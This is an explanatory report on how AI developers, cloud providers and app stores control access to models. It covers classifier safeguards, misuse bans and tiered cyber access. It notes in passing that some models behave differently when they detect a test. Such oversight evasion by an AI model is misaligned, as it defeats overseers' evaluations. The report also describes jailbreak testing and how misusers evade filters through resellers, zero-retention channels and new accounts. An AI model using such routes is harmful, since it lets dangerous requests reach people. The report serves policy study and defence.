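# Governing advanced AI through APIs and platforms, and the limits of companies' own safety commitments

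## How AI models reach their users, and who can set the rules

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models often keep them on their own computers and let people use them over the internet. Users reach a model through the company's own chat app or through another firm's product, which sends their questions to the model and returns its answers. The company running the model can therefore decide whom to serve, filter questions and answers, and cut off customers who break its rules. Cloud providers, model hubs (websites that distribute models) and app stores have some of the same powers over the AI products they carry. Companies already use these powers every day, mostly under rules they wrote themselves.

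### Hosted and open-weight models

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, software adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to what its makers want. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes the weights as encoding the system's knowledge and guiding how the model turns an input into a response. Most questions of control depend on who has this file, because anyone with the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without asking permission and change its behavior with further training.

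With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights and runs the model on the provider's servers. Outsiders' software sends requests through an application programming interface, or API, and receives only the answers. The provider can check each request and answer, and it can change the rules or withdraw the model at any time. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* uses OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model, as an example. OpenAI barred uses such as targeted political advertising, and could monitor customers and cut off those who broke the rules. Shevlane calls such arrangements structured access, meaning use at arm's length under technical and contractual limits.

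The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes this as a one-off interaction in which the developer uploads the model with some documentation, someone else downloads it, and the two need no further contact. Open release lets outside researchers study a model closely and lets anyone build on it, and Shevlane counts the loss of both as a real drawback of keeping models private. But people who release a model this way often can't tell what others do with it. A developer that finds its hosted model causing harm can shut off access, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

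The line between hosted and open-weight models is not sharp. Openness comes in degrees, as the OECD points out, since a developer can publish the code that runs a model but keep the weights, or publish the weights under a restrictive license. A cloud company can also run an open-weight model on its own servers, so that customers use it through an API without downloading the weights. To those customers it looks like a hosted model, but anyone the cloud company turns away can download the same weights and keep using the model. Strictly, a hosted model is one whose weights the provider has not released.

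### A tutoring app and the companies behind it

Few AI products come from a single company. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 large model providers and ran an automated search of public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. They found about 9,700 organizations linked by supply, investment, ownership and other relationships. They call one organization "upstream" of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, so chipmakers are far upstream and consumers are far downstream. Their map leaves out private deals, so the real network is probably denser.

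Khanmigo, a chatbot tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, is one example of how AI models reach users through apps. It runs on OpenAI's GPT models, according to *Khanmigo*, a review by Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families.

The model's developer is the first party that can refuse access. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* tells app makers that serve minors to take reasonable steps to keep content safe and age-appropriate, such as filtering content and providing a way to escalate high-risk conversations. OpenAI reserves the right to audit these app makers and can suspend or end their API access for repeated or serious failures. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a similar arrangement. When it wrote *Updating our Usage Policy*, its consumer terms barred people under 18, but it allowed other organizations to build products for minors, such as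 tutoring tools, if they added safety features and told users that they were dealing with AI. Anthropic says it audits these organizations periodically. An organization that has a high violation rate and will not adopt the safeguards when asked may lose its account.

A developer's rules also apply in apps built on its model. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes a "prompt stack," which ranks the instructions a model receives by authority. The developer's baseline rules come first, and neither the app maker nor the user can override them. The app maker's instructions come next ("you are a patient math tutor"), then the user's. The companies do not fully see each other's instructions, so when the tutor refuses a question, the app maker may not know whose rule caused the refusal.

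There is often a cloud provider between the developer and the app maker. In 2024 EdTechReview reported that the teachers' version of Khanmigo ran through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which sells OpenAI's models from Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's competitor Amazon Web Services (AWS), which offers models from many developers through a service named Bedrock, provides a clear example of how a cloud provider can refuse service. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may use classifiers, programs that sort text by type of harm, to check both what users send and what models return for violations of its own policies and the model developer's. If it finds a likely violation, it may ask the customer to explain, and may suspend a customer who does not answer or will not comply. The whole process is automated. AWS does not store the text or pass it to the outside developers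 whose models it sells, though it may share classifier statistics with them. This protects customers' privacy, but a developer selling through a cloud can therefore see less than one selling directly.

The app maker is closest to the student and can set narrower rules than a general-purpose developer such as OpenAI, whose customers use its models for many purposes besides schoolwork. Khan Academy's *What safety features does Khanmigo have?* lists software that flags harmful or inappropriate exchanges and emails an adult connected to the child's account. Khan Academy also caps daily use, because it found that long sessions drift away from schoolwork. According to Common Sense Media, Khan Academy also confines conversations to a set of activities that its staff trust more.

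A tutoring app usually has to go through an app store to reach phones. Apple reviews every app and can reject or remove one under its *App Review Guidelines*. An app that uses an outside service must have permission under that service's terms and be able to prove it. Before sharing users' personal data with another company's AI, the app must tell them and get their explicit consent. Apps in Apple's Kids Category may not send personally identifiable information to third parties, which is a demanding condition for a tutor whose model runs on another company's servers. On Android phones, Google holds app makers responsible for ensuring that their generative AI apps do not produce offensive or deceptive content. Developers can also reach users outside both stores through the open web, as Apple points out.

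The student comes last and has the least power. Students, parents and schools can decline to use the product, but their instructions rank lowest in the prompt stack. They also have obligations. For example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers the end users of any product that contains Claude, including people who may never have heard of Anthropic.

All these refusals have less effect when another supplier is available. In November 2025 OpenAI suspended the maker of an AI teddy bear for violating its policies. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the bear stayed on sale at US$99 and that the toymaker's website now named a chatbot from a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. A refusal stops a product only if the other possible suppliers also refuse or if the replacement is much worse.

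The power to refuse is also commercial power. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* describes how Anthropic supplied models to the coding app Cursor, then released a direct competitor, Claude Code. Some firms also occupy several places in the chain. Google, for example, develops models, rents out cloud computing and runs an app store. Such a company could apply one safety rule at every step, or use the same rule to put a rival at a disadvantage. Cen and colleagues warn that responsibility for what goes wrong becomes fragmented when many firms contribute to one product.

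### Software, promises and law

Refusing service is one way to constrain what people do with AI. More generally, a rule can be a technical control, which makes an act impossible or harder; a promise, which is embarrassing to break; or a law, which makes the act punishable. A rule against helping with malware (software written to damage or break into computers) can take any of these forms.

A company can enforce a rule technically with a filter. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes an automatic system that detects and blocks two categories of requests. The first is for activities with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. These stay blocked even for users granted special access. The second is for "dual-use" work, such as exploiting a software flaw, which attackers do but defenders also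 do to test their own systems. Anthropic blocks this by default too, but security professionals can apply for an exemption. A filter works immediately and without a court, but it has to infer intent from text. Anthropic expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and says approved users may still have legitimate work blocked. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 2* describes how motivated users also get around filters with carefully worded prompts, and concludes that such tools are a hurdle but not reliable protection.

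Anthropic also sets written rules through its usage policy, a contractual list of permitted and forbidden uses. Customers agree, for example, not to "create or distribute malware, ransomware, or other types of malicious code." If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may issue a warning, slow the customer's access or end it. The policy and the filter do not cover exactly the same uses, and the company states that being blocked does not in itself mean that a user has broken the policy. The policy also restricts customers much more than it restricts Anthropic, which can revise it and agree different restrictions with some government customers.

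A developer can also make a promise to the public, such as not releasing a model able to write dangerous malware until its filters pass certain tests. This is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires the company to make. If the company releases the model anyway, the most immediate consequences are a short period of bad press and some lost trust among customers and staff. These consequences may be serious for a company that depends on its reputation, but the company can decide to accept them.

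A law applies whether or not anyone has agreed to it. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage other people's computers by sending them malicious code, and an attacker who used AI to write the code has no special defense. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* state that the company's rules are "no substitute for legal requirements." But a statute against hacking applies to the hacker. To regulate the AI developer, a legislature would need a separate rule, such as a requirement to keep malware filters running, with fines for letting them lapse. Law is also slow, and enforcement usually comes after the damage is done.

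In practice, the forms depend on each other. A filter works only while someone chooses to leave it on, and the reason to do so has to come from the company's own convictions, its customers, its reputation, or the threat of a penalty.

### Two questions and the main answers to them

This raises two questions. The first is technical, and asks whether controls built into deployment (the way a developer makes its model available) can govern advanced AI at all. These controls would have to withstand determined misuse and cover the models that matter, including those that nobody accesses through an API. The evidence is mixed even for models that are behind an API. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that many safeguards are improving but risk management techniques remain fallible, according to AAP's *2026 International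 AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). One reason they are fallible is that some models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each.

The other question is whether developers will keep strict controls without external enforcement, meaning consequences imposed by someone the company does not control. Strict controls cost money, annoy honest customers and may send business to a competitor, so developers have an incentive to loosen them. Much of the debate concerns frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their strongest, or "frontier," models. Where no law requires one, even a detailed framework is a voluntary commitment.

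People who favor industry self-regulation argue that developers know their models best and can change a filter much faster than a legislature can pass a bill. President Trump has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and argues that a patchwork of state rules could stifle an industry that is racing China, KSL reported in October 2026 after leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact at the White House. Those who want binding law reply that companies should not judge their own conduct. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the pact "no substitute for hard law" and pointed out that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other. Both sides can cite that pace, since it makes legislation look slow and unsupervised companies look dangerous. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission who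 now helps lead the AI Now Institute, said self-regulation had failed even to ensure that companies comply with existing law.

Other proposals divide the work between developers and outsiders. Shevlane suggested that a trusted and neutral third party, rather than the developer, could decide which uses of a model to permit, and that governments could eventually ban some applications. The developer would still run the filters and close the accounts. Such schemes draw on the companies' expertise, but the third party's independence depends largely on who chooses and pays it. Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary of the US Treasury, told the Associated Press, in the report KSL carried, that evaluators can come under undue pressure when the companies they assess hire them.

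## How a hosted model enforces rules on each request

The provider of a hosted model can apply rules before, during and after each answer, and companies now run several such checks on ordinary conversations. The reasoning behind these checks goes back to Shevlane's argument for structured access, made when OpenAI's GPT-3 was one of the few examples of it.

### The case for structured access

AI researchers had mostly debated which results to publish and which to withhold. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that this choice was too crude, because a trained model is both information and a tool. The developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the model file.

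Withholding part of the information tends to work badly. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the code needed to generate text. The model was useless without such code, and users who found a substitute online got the whole chatbot, which was no safer.

Under structured access, the developer limits how people can use the model and stops them from altering or copying it. Otherwise, someone with the model's file could retrain it to remove the limits on use. A rival can copy a model even without the file by training a new model on its answers, which is one reason to cap the number of requests each customer may send. People can still do most of what they want with the model, including asking it questions, building products on it and, with permission, adapting it to their own data while it stays on the developer's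 servers.

Shevlane also considered building such limits into models that run on users' own devices. Developers can encrypt the weights so that the model works only with a secret key, or design the model so that its performance collapses if someone alters it. Some products, such as self-driving cars, need this approach because they cannot count on an internet connection. But Shevlane called it "an uphill struggle," because the user controls the computer. Shevlane preferred cloud hosting, where the developer can still monitor users and withdraw access.

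One objection to hosted models is that they give a few companies power over a technology that many people need. Shevlane replied that publishing a model does not share out that power, because each user can use the model freely but has no say in how others use it, and organizations that are already powerful may gain the most. This reply answers advocates of open release better than it answers people who distrust the companies. The developer sets the rules until a government or the neutral third party that Shevlane proposed does so.

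### From account to answer

Suppose a biology student asks Claude how vaccine makers grow viruses. The request arrives with a login or an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer. The provider can refuse the request immediately if it has banned the account or does not serve the student's country, or if the account has used up its quota. The usage policy the student accepted at signup gives the provider grounds to act later.

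These checks require few resources and stop known offenders, but they identify an account, not the person using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes networks of accounts opened with false identities and stolen payment cards. One account belonged to a reseller that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers.

Next, the question goes through a safeguard classifier. Anthropic's classifiers are language models trained only for this job, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how the company makes them. Staff write a constitution, which lists the categories of content the model may and may not discuss. A constitution on chemical weapons, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. Another language model then writes example questions and answers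 for each category, and software paraphrases and translates them to add variety. The company trains the classifier on these examples. Without the harmless categories, the classifier would block too many ordinary questions. When a new danger appears, staff can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

The student's question then reaches the model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests. This training adds no computation to each request, and it stops many people who simply ask for something dangerous. It is much less effective against skilled attackers. Sharma and colleagues tried a sample of their testers' attacks on versions of a model with different protections. Without refusal training, the model gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, probably a low figure because the testers had reworded their questions so heavily. Refusal training reduced this only to about 14%.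 Adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%.

The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a set threshold. The provider needs this check because a harmless-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer. Checking during writing spares the user a wait, but the provider cannot take back words already on the screen. Errors in the surrounding software can also delay the cutoff. During Anthropic's tests, one such error let testers see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

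The provider can keep checking an exchange after the user has received the answer. If it stores the exchange, slower and more accurate classifiers can search it later, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. These classifiers run too late to block the answer, but they can show where the faster filters failed and which accounts need closer review. Staff can then warn the customer, restrict the account or close it. This takes staff time and requires the company to keep and sometimes read its customers' conversations.

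### How well Anthropic's classifiers work

Anthropic switched on classifiers of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3), its name for a stricter set of safeguards. At first they covered only biological weapons. After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic expected that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. It therefore worried mainly about a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. It did not design the classifiers to withhold single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

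Sharma and colleagues had tested an early version by inviting 405 people to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None of them got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product.

A later version was practical because it raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. This is a strong result, but the thousands of hours of human testing were on an earlier version, which did not have the low refusal rate.

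Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to get past another early version of the classifiers. In it, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got through all eight, after an average of 50 hours' work. The report also covers tests of the classifiers Anthropic was preparing for release, which show that a block rate means little unless the reader knows what the questions were. These classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of harmful biology questions, but only 64.6% and 72.3% of two sets of sensitive questions written by other researchers. Anthropic had not expected to block everything in those two sets, because the researchers had left out the most dangerous material.

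Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the compute the system needs. They first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together, since some answers look dangerous only alongside the question. This worked better but used 50% more compute. They then added a lightweight classifier that screens each exchange first and sends only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. The lightweight classifier can be oversensitive because the exchanges it flags get a second check rather than a refusal.

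In the final version, the first check is a "linear probe." It takes numbers that the model has already computed while writing its answer, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The training also averages scores over neighboring tokens, so that one odd word does not set off an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. When the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a separate classifier scores it too, and the system combines the two:

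final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares the four designs. A "serious gap" means an attack got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious gaps found per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
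| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last row's refusal rate comes from December 2025, when Anthropic ran the final system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage. Anthropic estimates that the extra computation is roughly 1% of what it takes to run Claude Opus 4, and says the refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's.

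The cost saving is large and clear, but the other gains are less certain. The 87% drop in refusals is measured against the 0.38% rate published in 2025, but the older design in the table, which Cunningham and colleagues built for comparison, had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Testers found one serious security gap in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate they would have found three or four, so luck could explain much of the difference.

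Outside testers still get past such safeguards. Anthropic plans for this, and in 2025 it expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It pays people who report gaps and then retrains its classifiers. In one experiment, training on earlier attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying it could take days.

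The retraining also raised wrongful blocks on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Most people never ask Claude about viruses, so an average over all traffic understates how often the filters wrongly block biologists. Anthropic exempts some vetted organizations for this reason, but a student with a question about vaccines is unlikely to qualify.

### Why most alarms are false

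Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. In an invented example, a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests, or 95, but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If the provider banned every flagged customer, almost everyone it banned would be innocent. If its staff reviewed every flagged exchange, they would read about 106 for each harmful one.

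Counting flags by account helps, because misuse tends to be concentrated in a few accounts. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts with 100 requests each, and that two of these accounts each sent 50 harmful requests. Each of those two would receive about 48 flags, while an honest account would receive 0.1 on average. If false alarms were random, the chance of even one honest account reaching five flags would be less than 1%. By reviewing only accounts with five or more flags, the provider would find both offenders and almost nobody else.

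Some legitimate users set off more false alarms than others. A virologist may trigger the biology filter every day, so a high count is a reason for a person to review the account, not proof of misuse. Offenders can also spread their requests over many accounts, so investigators look for signs that accounts are linked, such as shared internet connections.

Some harm is visible only across many conversations. In April 2026 Anthropic found an app studio using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps. Over two weeks these characters talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio charged the users for messages and told them that everyone on the apps was human. Its instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

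### What bans achieve, and what misuse reports can show

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on people they have banned. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had closed groups of accounts traced to Russia and Iran. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the Iranian group used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them under the names of invented journalists. News outlets ran nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, when OpenAI exposed the campaign.

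The Russian group ran a fake research center in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that those employees, not ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of what the center published. Losing access to a model does not necessarily end an operation like this.

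Banned users can return. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* recounts a case from Anthropic's September 2026 report. In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study mutations that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily. Anthropic traced the request to a reseller serving dozens of researchers in a country where it does not offer Claude, and banned the accounts. The reseller returned within days under new identities. Its software already sent any prompt that Claude refused to a competitor's more permissive model. Companies can try to make returning harder, as OpenAI did when it banned a Cambodian scam operation and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

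Filters can still limit the help such users get. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning bird flu experiments, but used older, weaker models. Anthropic believes that the researcher had to use these because of the filters on its stronger models, and that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help.

In two more cases, researchers redesigned toxins and venoms with little interference from Anthropic's classifier, which the company built to keep novices from making known weapons. These were experts working on new compounds that could become painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concluded that no filter can reliably tell from a request's text which purpose it serves, and that the company needs to know who is asking. It has also tightened its filters, and its latest models restrict a much wider range of biology questions, according to Business Today's *Claude AI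 was used in five cases linked to potential bioweapons research*.

These cases show that monitoring finds some serious misuse, but not what share it finds, because nobody knows how many offenders go undetected. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel ones, which it says "aren't typical misuse."

Totals of disrupted networks and banned accounts are also hard to interpret, because a rise could reflect better detection or more crime. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, and Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each company also sees only some of the misuse, since offenders may use different companies' models at different stages of their work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026)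 points out.

A provider can measure detection more directly by using known attackers. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would run its monitoring on the people it pays to attack its safeguards, to see how well the monitoring identifies those who succeed. This gives an actual detection rate, although paid testers have less reason than criminals to hide.

### Customers who want no records

Many businesses do not want an AI company to keep their confidential text, so some ask for zero data retention, which means the provider does not store requests or answers after processing them. Real-time filters can still work, as they do on Amazon's Bedrock service. But the slower classifiers have no stored text to search, and investigators cannot read what a suspicious customer asked.

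The reseller in the chikungunya case sent its traffic through a zero-retention channel to hide the content. Anthropic says abusing these channels is one of the ways state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls. It now argues that providers can safely offer advanced biology capabilities only if they keep some data.

A provider could compromise by storing only the classifiers' scores, which would let it count flags per account but not check whether the flags were right. It could keep text only from flagged exchanges, though most of that text would come from innocent customers if harmful requests are as rare as in the invented example. Or it could require records only from customers who want the most dangerous capabilities. This seems the most reasonable option because it protects most businesses' privacy, but it does nothing about misuse that needs only ordinary capabilities, such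 as the dating fraud. Shevlane saw the conflict between monitoring and privacy in 2022 and hoped that technical methods would allow monitoring without exposing what users do.

### What outside researchers can check

Structured access was supposed to preserve outside research as well as ordinary use. Through an API, researchers can send a model questions and study its answers, which is how they measured GPT-3's truthfulness and biases. Shevlane argued that researchers also need to examine a model's internal workings and compare versions from different stages of its training in order to understand it well enough to help make it safe. Shevlane doubted that any company could make a model safe alone.

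The safeguards are also hard for outsiders to check. Nearly all the published figures on Anthropic's classifiers come from Anthropic. Outsiders with an API account can try to break the filters, but they risk a ban because unauthorized testing looks much like an attack. They can't measure how many legitimate requests the filters block, because only the company sees the traffic. They also can't test the probe separately, because it depends on numbers inside the model that they can't see.

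Anthropic has let government AI institutes in Britain and the United States, and the research organization FAR.AI, attack versions of its classifiers. But it published only a redacted version of its ASL-3 safeguards report and kept the details of the attacks it is guarding against private, partly because those details could help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public unable to judge whether the safeguards cover the right dangers.

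Shevlane suggested that researchers could send their analysis software to the developer, which would run it on the private model and return the results. Approved researchers could also have logins with deeper access than customers get. But detailed knowledge of a model's workings may help someone copy it, so the developer has both security and commercial reasons to share little. Shevlane proposed that governments could require a minimum level of access, which would leave the company less discretion over how much to share.

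## Verified users, tiered access and government approval

Filters cannot reliably distinguish attackers from defenders by the text of a request, so AI companies have begun to verify some users and give them capabilities they refuse the general public. This is called tiered access. At first the companies alone chose these users, but in June 2026 the US government began to take part in choosing them.

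### Why the provider needs to know who is asking

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for code that exploits a flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The flaw is public and a fix is available. The same request, word for word, could come from a company's security team that wants to check that the fix works on its own servers, or from a criminal who wants to break into servers whose owners have not installed it.

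When an honest user and an attacker send the same request, a provider that sees only the words has to help both or refuse both. Anthropic refuses by default, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its classifiers also block. The company made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, than for any earlier model. With the margin, a user who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only harmless material, but honest users, especially security staff, get more refusals. Also in June 2026, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of its strongest model's hacking skills.

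Verifying the user removes part of the ambiguity. OpenAI points out that a provider also needs to know which systems the user is targeting and whether the work is authorized. A qualified tester can attack a company that never agreed to be tested, and an employee of a respectable firm can turn to crime. For these reasons, OpenAI and Anthropic keep some filters on for verified users.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

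OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By May the company offered three levels of access, and it used the React flaw to show how they differed. The default version of GPT-5.5 refused to write the exploit and offered safer help, such as a tool for finding affected software. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and a guide to using it, but refused a request to run the exploit on a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model at the third level, built a tool for doing so.

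OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than the ordinary model, and it was not much more skilled. In return for access, OpenAI required users at the third level to accept stronger verification and closer control of their accounts.

Trusted Access is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and has two tiers above the standard one. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds advanced security assessments, in which testers may attack systems with the owner's permission. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but only organizations can apply for Red. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely, and paying for a contract does not guarantee approval.

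The tiers also differ in which models they cover. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, for example, but reducing them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red. An independent researcher therefore can't normally get reduced refusals on OpenAI's newest models, however good their record. Even organizations with Red need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model.

Approval creates a new risk because anyone who takes over an approved account gains its privileges. Since June 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive models to turn on login protection that resists phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving up their passwords. Organizations can instead attest that their own login systems have such protection. Reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects. Customers also may not resell Daybreak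 access or build it into products for outsiders, because OpenAI would not have verified the people making the requests.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with a short list of organizations that it chose itself. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). These organizations were meant to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

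Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to join the program, and that the company had just expanded it to more than 200 companies and governments. Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program let vetted security professionals use its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks.

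On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. All three include its recent Mythos models, so a researcher with an ordinary paid subscription can now apply to use successors of the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April. The tiers differ in what the models will help with. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

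| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking for flaws | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
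| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals prove who they are with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Defense Access, an applicant also describes its security work and attests that its accounts have certain protections. Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant does this kind of work. A firm that tests other companies' security can qualify with one proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly cataloged flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

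The account rules are stricter than those for ordinary customers. An API key normally works for anyone who holds it, so Anthropic makes Defense Access users replace theirs at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier and will require login protection that resists phishing. Organizations seeking the higher tiers must attest that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use. Anthropic can enforce the key rule through its own software, but it seems to rely largely on the applicant's word for background checks.

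The program also depends on monitoring what members do. Anthropic requires most members to let it store their data, but organizations with an existing exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the program without storage. Because Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of flagged exchanges, Anthropic limits the program there to customers with an exemption.

Every tier prohibits some conduct, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can also turn away applicants who present no obvious danger themselves. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists as factors the laws of the country where an organization operates, the chance that someone could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable concerns about where a capability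 may end up, but they leave Anthropic wide discretion, and a rejected applicant's main remedy is to reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

By Anthropic's figures, wider access for defenders has had large benefits. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated critical or high severity. The count comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic believes the real total is at least five times higher. Finding a flaw does not fix it, but these numbers make it hard to argue that the company should have kept the model to itself.

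### How much the tiers change

Anthropic tested the new tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The benchmark has ten challenges, and the model attempted each one five times under each tier's safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* gives the results. Without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

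ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded on these ten challenges 68% of the time under Red Team Access and 67.6% of the time with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some acts in that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but the filters did not prevent anything the benchmark required.

The tiers substantially change what the model will do. Defense Access opens up defensive work while still stopping most complete attacks. But if each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk could be lower, because the four successes may have come from one or two easy challenges. About 18 of the 20 attempts would also be blocked, which should attract a reviewer's attention.

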